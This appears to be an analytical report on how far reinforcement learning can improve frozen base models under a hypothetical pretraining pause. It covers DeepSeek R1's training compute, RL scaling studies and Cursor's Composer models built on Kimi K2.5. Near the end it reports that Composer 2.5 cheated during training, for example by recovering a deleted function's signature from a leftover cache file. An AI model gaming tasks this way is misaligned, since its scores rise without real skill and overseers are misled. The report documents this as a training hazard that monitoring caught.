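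The AIME 2024 problems may have been in V3's pretraining data, which run to July 2024, after the exam took place. DeepSeek deleted every text that shared a sequence of ten words or word pieces with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that paraphrases could have survived. CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off, is a cleaner test, and R1 scored 78.8% on it to V3's 43.2%. The early comparisons also make the gains look too small, because DeepSeek used answers from an internal version of R1 to post-train V3. The V3 row therefore includes some of what R1 had learned.

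### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first showing it examples of good answers, because DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, describes the method.

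The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks them against the known solution or, for code, a set of test cases. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge these tasks because a model under heavy training tends to find and exploit the judge's flaws.

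The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the other 15. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one update.

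If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes gets hard questions right. DeepSeek thinks V3's base could do this because its pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code. It also found many answers written by OpenAI's models on some of the web pages in that text, so V3 may have gained some ability from them indirectly.

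Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The answers also got longer without any reward for length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as the model learned to go back over its work. Part of R1-Zero's gain came from longer answers, which require more inference-time compute that users must supply for every question. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, both the length and the score jumped.

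R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English in the same line of reasoning, and the model did poorly on tasks outside its training. DeepSeek turned the method into a usable product in four more stages. The table tracks results across these stages on AIME, IF-Eval (which tests following precise instructions), and Codeforces (a rating based on programming contests).

| Model | Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Codeforces rating |
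|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

To make the readable examples, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3's original base on these examples to produce Dev1, which followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. The next stage recovered most of that loss and also rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language.

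Dev2 then generated most of the data for the next round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 of its correct solutions and added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It again fine-tuned V3's base rather than the latest model. Much of what the model had learned by trial and error therefore reached the next version as text, which anyone with the files could use on another base. In the last stage, DeepSeek combined the rewards for checkable answers with reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. It used the reward models for only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because with longer training their reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

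R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME, 79.8% to 79.2%. Its RL training helped less with practical software work, where R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems and V3 solved 42.0% with the same harness. DeepSeek said it had used little RL on such work because checking the results takes a long time, which slows training.

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on the same 800,000 examples. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they reasoned better than the instruction-tuned versions of those models. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. By the rule of thumb used for V3, three passes for the largest model take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A pause would limit this kind of training the least, because the compute-intensive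 exploration has already been done and its results are saved as text.

### R1's training in FLOP

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. These runs used 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the total cost was $294,000, excluding DeepSeek's earlier trials on a smaller model and the training of V3.

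The RL for R1-Zero and R1 took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of the computation in V3's pretraining, assuming the chips ran at the same speed in both. V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per chip per second. The RL took 142,000 GPU-hours, or 5.1 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At an H800's peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, the RL would have taken 10²⁴ FLOP, but large training runs fall far short of that peak, and V3's pretraining ran at around a sixth of it.

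The weakest assumption is that the chips ran as efficiently during RL as during pretraining. They probably didn't, because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text one token at a time, and some of the time goes to running the model's code on test cases. Counting tokens gives a rough check. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers per update, which comes to at most 2.1 × 10¹¹ tokens over the whole run, if every answer had reached the length limit. Writing a token, comparing it with a reference copy of the model and training on it takes about ten operations per active parameter, for a total of 8 × 10²² FLOP. The hours method gives 1.1 × 10²³ for R1-Zero alone. The token count ignores the extra attention work that long answers require, so it isn't a strict upper bound, but both estimates are near 10²³.

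That is close to the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which only makes sense if it includes the base model's training. Guthmann's scenario is stricter than the treaty. It allows a hundredth of V3's training computation per year, or 3 × 10²² FLOP, so a team would need about five years to repeat R1's RL.

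Post-training has also taken a growing share of the budget. For V3, it used 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, not counting the internal R1 model that supplied some of the data. For R1, it used about 5%. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of the pretraining budget. If that refers to V3's pretraining, it would be at least 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice what R1's post-training used.

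### More pretraining on the old base

R1 and the March and May 2025 updates used V3's base unchanged. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), V3-0324 had the same parameter count and architecture as V3. V3.1 and V3.2 are harder to classify.

Developers usually train a new model on short passages first, then extend it to long documents with further training. For V3, DeepSeek did this with about 63 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 63 billion in sequences of 128,000. For V3.1, it returned to the original base and repeated the two phases with 630 billion and 209 billion tokens, which together equal almost 6% of V3's original pretraining data. DeepSeek also updated the tokenizer but still started from the old weights, and the only tokenizer change the model card mentions is an added marker that separates reasoning from the answer.

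V3.1's extension took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, slightly more than R1's RL, but it may have used far more chip time than that suggests. The original extension took 119,000 GPU-hours for its 126 billion tokens, about five times as many per token as ordinary pretraining, partly because attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer. At the same rate, V3.1's extension would have taken around 800,000 GPU-hours, or 30% of V3's pretraining, though DeepSeek may have found more efficient methods. A regulator who converted those hours to FLOP at V3's pretraining speed would get about 9 × 10²³, nearly five times the rule-of-thumb estimate.

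V3.2 changed the network itself. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a sparse version, in which a small added component quickly scores all the earlier tokens and the main network attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token document, the main network attends to about a sixtieth of the usual number of tokens.

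DeepSeek added this component to the existing weights in two steps. It first froze the rest of the model and trained only the new component on 2.1 billion tokens, to make its ratings match the old attention. It then trained all the weights together on another 943.7 billion tokens of long documents, at the low learning rate it had used for the final part of V3's pretraining. By the rule of thumb, this took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

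After this training, an experimental version from September 2025 performed about the same as the last version of V3.1, and users rated the two almost equally in blind comparisons. The new version needed much less compute on long texts, which helped with later post-training, where DeepSeek had identified the compute used by attention as an obstacle. For the final V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then trained one general model on their output and continued with RL on all the fields together. For tool use, it built more than 1,800 practice environments with 85,000 prompts.

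DeepSeek says V3.2 performs about as well as GPT-5 on several reasoning benchmarks. V3.2-Speciale, a variant it trained only on reasoning, reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads for mathematics and informatics. These are the company's own comparisons, and it acknowledges in the same report that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening.

### New training or post-training?

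DeepSeek's labels for V3.1's extra training differ. The model card calls it long context extension, while a release note describes it as 840 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The V3.2 report lists the corresponding step under the heading of continued pre-training and calls the result a new base model.

If a pause banned new pretraining of any size, both steps should count as new training, because the model learned by predicting the next token of ordinary documents, all its weights changed, and DeepSeek ended up with a different base model. RL, which improved the scores most, would remain legal. If the pause instead banned only runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, both steps would be allowed as separate runs, though V3.1's might come close to the limit if inspectors counted chip-hours. A rule that added each step's computation to the computation already used to train the weights would forbid both,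 and R1 as well, since V3's pretraining alone exceeds that limit.

For DeepSeek in 2025, the classification would have mattered less than it seems. R1-0528 needed no extra pretraining and reasoned about as well as V3.1. A ban on continued pretraining would mainly have limited the gains in long-document work and running costs, and perhaps in tool use. DeepSeek credits post-training for V3.1's better tool use, but agents produce long transcripts, and training on long texts probably helped the model keep track of them. DeepSeek has not published a test that separates the two effects. Without the more efficient attention, V3.2's large RL budget would also have covered less training.

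The old base's main weakness seems to have been factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them obscure, V3 answered 24.9% correctly and R1, after all its RL, answered 30.1%, while o1 answered 47.0%. Rewarding a model for correct reasoning does little to teach it facts it never stored. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's weaker world knowledge to using fewer FLOP in training than the leading closed models.

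The new base improved factual recall. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, beat every earlier open model by 20 percentage points on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The smaller V4-Flash did much worse than V4-Pro on knowledge, as DeepSeek had expected because larger models retain more from pretraining, but it still beat the previous best open model at reasoning about code and mathematics. A pause in 2025 would have kept DeepSeek on V3's weaker factual recall, though users with a search engine might have noticed less of a difference. V3.1 answered 93.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when DeepSeek let it search the web.

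## Experiments on how far reinforcement learning can push a fixed model

Between releases, DeepSeek changed the rewards, the training data, the answer length and sometimes the pretraining, so comparing its models doesn't isolate what RL contributed. Controlled studies start every run from the same open weights and change only the RL. Since early 2025, researchers have used such studies to ask whether RL can teach a model something its base could never do, and how fast the gains shrink as the RL run grows. Most of the models are small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

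### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University disputed the common view that RL lets language models discover new ways to reason. They gave base models and their RL-trained versions many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

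If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 2% chance per attempt becomes a 92% chance over 128 attempts. Suppose a base model has that 2% chance on every problem in a test, and RL raises it to 60% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while pass@128 falls from 92% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only half the problems, however many attempts it gets.

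Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. For mathematics they used the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The RL models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

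A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the final number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one answer rested on valid reasoning. The same was true of the RL model for 23 out of 25. Coding tasks, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing is almost useless, gave the same pattern as mathematics. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's answers, which suggests it could have written them itself, but the team checked this on only two problems.

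*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* concludes that the base model sets an upper limit on what RL can reach. If that is right, a pause on pretraining would cap every open model, and anyone could estimate the cap today by sampling the base model a few hundred times per problem. Models would still have a lot of room to improve before reaching it. In the paper's tests of six RL algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 after training (the share of problems solved in one attempt) stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts).

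Reliability at each step also matters more when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. So even RL that only strengthened existing skills could let a model complete long tasks that it rarely completed before.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers beat its base model regardless of how many attempts each was allowed. Distillation can therefore take a frozen open base beyond its original range, as long as a stronger model is available to learn from.

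The main reply was that the RL runs had been too short, a possibility that Yue and colleagues had left open. In the ProRL project, Nvidia researchers trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters for much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the Nvidia team argued that the longer training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) points out that these gains came from tasks where the base model did badly, specifically puzzles with letters laid out in two dimensions.

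*RL Grokking Recipe* provides a cleaner case, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS, with 742 problems for training and 100 for testing. The starting model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. After RL in stages, it solved all of them. The stages probably mattered, because RL that rewards only correct answers gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer is wrong. *h1* (2025) reports something similar for longer problems. RL on ordinary GSM8K questions did not take the model beyond what the starting model could already do, but RL on chains of questions that grew longer during training beat the starting model even at 128 attempts.

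Two studies from 2026 explain how both sides could be right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 maths problems and allowed each model up to 1,024 attempts. Pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 usually fell, especially in mathematics, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the Qwen base rarely solved, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. The same maths training moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, so a fine-tuner who improves one skill can unintentionally weaken another.

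Cheng and colleagues also sorted Qwen's solutions by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base's 16 answers to that question. Some of these methods may not be new to the base, since a method it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also use a mathematical model to show that the range of problems a language model can solve in a given number of attempts can grow or shrink even if RL only changes how often it picks each strategy it already has.

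Chess avoids some of this difficulty, because a position has a short list of legal moves and researchers can estimate the probability a model assigns to each. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning, and applied RL to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

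RL can make a skill usable when the base model succeeds only 0.01% of the time, and for a pause it matters little whether the base model counts as already having that skill. The experiments suggest that ordinary RL on maths and code mainly makes a base model more reliable at things it can already do, while training on carefully staged tasks can teach it skills it practically lacked. They have shown the second effect only on puzzles and chained exercises, for which researchers can generate unlimited easy versions.

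### A curve that levels off

How far RL can take a model also depends on what happens as the computation grows. Khatri and colleagues, mostly working at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

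R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited computation. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs, so with a larger B the model gets close to its ceiling sooner after the midpoint.

For their longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and obtained A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909. At 100,000 hours, (10,909 ÷ 100,000)^1.70 is about 0.023, so the model should have made 1 ÷ 1.023, or about 98%, of its total gain, compared with 93% at 50,000 hours. With an illustrative starting pass rate of 25%, the predicted pass rate is 61.7% at 50,000 hours and 63.6% at 100,000. The team continued the run to 100,000 hours, and the results followed the predicted curve closely.

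At a million GPU-hours, more than anyone has tested, the same formula predicts a pass rate just under 64.5%, less than one percentage point above its prediction for 100,000 hours. The prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%. Starting the fit slightly later lowered that to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, which is a good reason to prefer it, though a run of 100,000 hours can't rule out slow gains far beyond that point.

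The ceiling also belongs to a particular training recipe as well as to a particular model. The table compares some of the team's runs.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | Midpoint in GPU-hours (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard recipe | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| 8B model, larger batches | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger base model | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

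Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.5 points, though the model improved more slowly at first. Earlier in the project, computing the model's last layer at higher precision had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. These improvements overlap, since undoing any single one in the finished recipe changed the ceiling very little. Still, researchers raised the ceiling of a fixed model by about ten points through better methods alone, and a pause on pretraining would not stop such research.

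Later evidence from a much larger model is thinner. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, with steady gains on held-out problems. Meta takes this as a sign that RL made its closed model more reliable without narrowing its reasoning. The result is consistent with both Khatri and Yue, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, and 16 attempts are too few to test for narrowing, which usually shows up at tens or hundreds of attempts.

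Shen and colleagues had the same problem with chess. Most of their runs ended before the curve began to flatten, so they could not estimate the ceiling and fitted a straight line instead. A developer who sees steady gains from RL therefore can't tell from the early part of the curve whether the gains will last through one more tenfold increase in computation or three. Cheng and colleagues tested both kinds of curve on their own runs and found that the accuracy of the predictions varied with the training data and the subject of the test.

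### The price of each further gain

In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much RL it takes to improve a model, using the slopes of charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Raising the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times more inference. The same rise would take roughly 10,000 times more RL. In general, ten times more RL improves performance about as much as three times more inference.

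Ord then compares RL with the hundredfold increases in pretraining between OpenAI's early generations. Other researchers estimate that matching one such increase with inference takes about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching it with RL would take about a million times more RL compute. This figure combines three rough estimates, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of one of the key charts. But even if the figure is off by a factor of ten or a hundred, RL would still need a very large amount of compute to substitute for a better base model.

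Scaling up RL was nevertheless cheap at first, because companies started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, if RL had added 1% to the cost of training o1, using ten times more RL for o3 would have brought the total to only 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

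The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports Epoch AI's figures from 2025, when reasoning training typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and the whole training of xAI's Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶. Reasoning training for Nvidia's open model Llama-Nemotron Ultra needed about 140,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the figure for R1. The compute used for RL could therefore grow between 100 and 1,000 times before it matched the largest runs. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* considers what would happen if jumps like the one from o1 to o3, which was more than tenfold, continued. Two or three such jumps would have closed the gap. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

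Ord concluded that one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute might remain, after which scaling would be too expensive to continue for long. The S-curves of Khatri and colleagues also show diminishing returns, but they show that a better recipe can match the gains from a much larger run. Ord's rule leaves out such improvements because his charts mostly compare compute within one company's method. Applied to open models, the rule implies that outsiders have more room to scale RL than OpenAI does, since many released models have had far less RL than pretraining.

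### Better bases give better returns

RL does more for a well-pretrained model. Shen and colleagues measured this with chess models of between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, and swept 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on four of the sizes. They found that a model's score after a given amount of RL follows closely from its pretraining loss, the prediction error at the end of pretraining. The rank correlation was 0.93 for small amounts of RL and 0.99 for large ones. Longer pretraining also made the score rise faster with each tenfold increase in RL. They summarise the result in one equation:

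score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

C is the computation used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. A pause on pretraining fixes f and g, so only C can grow. Developers would lose the higher starting point of the next base model and the faster improvement that RL would have brought on top of it. The equation holds only while the test is hard enough, because the curve flattens as models approach full marks.

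Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ordinary text and found the same relationships, using one 1-billion-parameter model saved at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining. They also used the chess equation to work out how a developer should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% to 28%, so even the largest simulated budgets went mostly to pretraining. A pause would force developers far from that division. But the chess models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the exact percentages probably mean little outside the experiment.

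Larger models show the same advantage. With RL, Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score using one sixth of the GPU-hours, and its ceiling was higher. In Magic's experiment, the base model with ten times more pretraining also did far better after a short RL run.

For longer tasks with tools, the best evidence comes from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which applied the same RL to models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning test. Larger models learned faster and reached higher scores under every reward. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added 15.8 points with one way of scoring the plans and 7.1 with another. The study calls the base model's capacity a primary bottleneck for complex agent tasks. If the same is true of much larger models, a pause on pretraining would especially slow progress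 on agents, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on an open model the size of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3.

### One, two and three years on frozen weights

Ord's rule gives a rough forecast of what extra RL computation alone would add. Sixty points for a 10,000-fold increase is about 15 points per tenfold increase, in the middle range of a benchmark like AIME. Under Guthmann's yearly allowance, a team starting from R1 could add 19% to the model's RL computation in one year, for a gain of about one point. Three years would add 56%, for a gain of about three points.

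A leading laboratory could do more. If it had split its training computation evenly between pretraining and RL, as xAI seems to have done for Grok 4, and a ban made it move everything to RL, its RL computation would double. That would add about 4.5 points, but only once. Further gains would depend on buying chips. If we assume its computing power tripled every year, it would gain around seven points a year.

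These forecasts are almost certainly too low for the first year, because they assume that nobody improves the method. DeepSeek's rapid gains on V3 in early 2025 came mostly from a new method. Later releases kept improving at software work after their maths scores had levelled off, which fits the idea that each skill has its own curve. Khatri and colleagues also found separate curves for maths and code when they trained one model on both together. A base model with weak results at some kind of work, such as running a laboratory instrument or managing a long project, may still have the steep part of that curve ahead of it.

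Progress in a second year of the pause would therefore depend on how many skills RL had not yet been applied to and on whether people could build tasks with checkable answers for them. Mathematics and programming, where developers have already spent most of their effort, would probably improve slowly. Recipe improvements like those of Khatri and colleagues could add a few points at a time, and distillation would help only models weaker than the strongest ones.

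There is no direct evidence about what would happen in a third year. The longest controlled run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or about seven weeks on the 80 chips Khatri and colleagues used, and the experiments tested short problems on models that are tiny by the standards of December 2026. They can't settle whether RL could turn current base models into capable AI researchers, which would change the pace of everything else. They also don't test whether new skills learned on staged puzzles carry over to work that takes a person weeks, where each attempt is slow and expensive to check.

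## Cursor's Composer and low-cost fine-tunes: outsiders training released weights

DeepSeek improved its own weights, and most of the controlled RL experiments used small models. During a pause, many organisations would hold strong open weights trained by others, so it matters how much an outsider can improve them and how much training that takes. The projects with published figures range from a few dollars of rented chip time to a training effort nearly six times the size of the one that produced the original model.

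### Composer 2 and its Chinese base

Cursor is an American company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its post launching the coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 did not name the underlying model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Users soon found that Composer 2 was a modified version of Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open models, and both companies confirmed this. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot described K2.5 as the foundation of Composer 2 and said Cursor used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

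Cursor then published its method in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Cursor chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge, tracking a program's changing state, and perplexity over Cursor's own code, much as OpenAI scores its base models.

The first stage was continued pretraining on a large mixture of text, mostly code. Cursor spent most of the computation on passages of 32,000 tokens, extended the model's context to 256,000 tokens, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether this stage helps later RL, Cursor applied it to a smaller Qwen coding model with three different amounts of computation, then gave each version the same RL. The versions with lower prediction error earned more reward, as Shen and colleagues also found with chess. Cursor credited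 its gains over the previous Composer to this stage, which it had not tried before.

The second stage was large-scale RL on coding tasks inside a copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The model makes several attempts at each task, and Cursor rewards code that is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice. Cursor's algorithm resembles DeepSeek's GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards for each task. Dividing would exaggerate trivial differences. If half the attempts at a task earned a reward of 1.00 and the other half 0.99, they would get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half had succeeded and half had failed.

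Cursor also trained the model to work past the limit of its context window. When an attempt gets too long, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so the model learns what information to keep.

The chips for this stage didn't need to be in one place. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts, and after each update Cursor sent them only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A regulator looking for RL would therefore have more sites to watch than one looking for pretraining, though it could still look for the one large cluster that updates the weights.

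### How much Cursor added

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

These are scores in Cursor's harness, with the developers' own figures in brackets where they exist. CursorBench consists of short, vague requests that Cursor's engineers really made. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than K2.5 on CursorBench and beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2.

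The 25-point gain overstates how much the model improved in general, because Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness used for the test, while K2.5 had no training in it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, K2.5 scores eight points higher with Moonshot's setup than with Cursor's, and Composer 2 scores less than a point above Moonshot's figure. The estimated gain on Terminal-Bench falls in between, at 11 to 14 points. Cursor's training clearly made K2.5 much better at the work Cursor's customers do, but it may have done little for isolated bug fixes.

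The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also argues that RL can add new abilities, which is disputed. Both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during RL, which Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on maths. Cursor's result doesn't refute theirs, because a narrowing of what a model can solve often appears only after tens or hundreds of attempts, but it is rare evidence from a very large model on long tasks.

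According to Cursor's Lee Robinson, about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, and the rest came from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore added about three times as much computation as Moonshot had used, which matters for laws that consider how much computation a modifier contributes. Guthmann's scenario allows a hundredth of the original computation per year, so Cursor's addition was about 300 times that yearly allowance.

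Robinson gave only a proportion, so the absolute size is a guess. If K2.5 took as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, which uses a similar number of parameters per token, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip efficiency of V3's pretraining, that would take 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The actual cost was probably higher, because K2.5 may have taken more computation than V3 and RL usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

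### Composer 2.5, and then a new base

Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company needed harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

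Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in very long attempts. A call to a tool that doesn't exist, for example, barely affects the final reward when it is one of hundreds of actions. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. The model in effect acts as its own teacher, so this technique would still work in a pause that cut off access to stronger models.

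The larger supply of tasks led to more cheating. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring software. Anyone who trains on automatically generated tasks would need similar checks, or the model's scores would rise without its skill improving.

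For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share of the total computation rose to 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. With the base unchanged, that means Cursor's training used 5.7 times as much computation as the base's, up from 3 times. On a revised CursorBench, the model scored 63.2%, between two settings of Claude Opus 4.7 (61.6% and 64.8%) and ahead of GPT-5.5 at its default setting (59.2%). It also ranked third on an outside measure, Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

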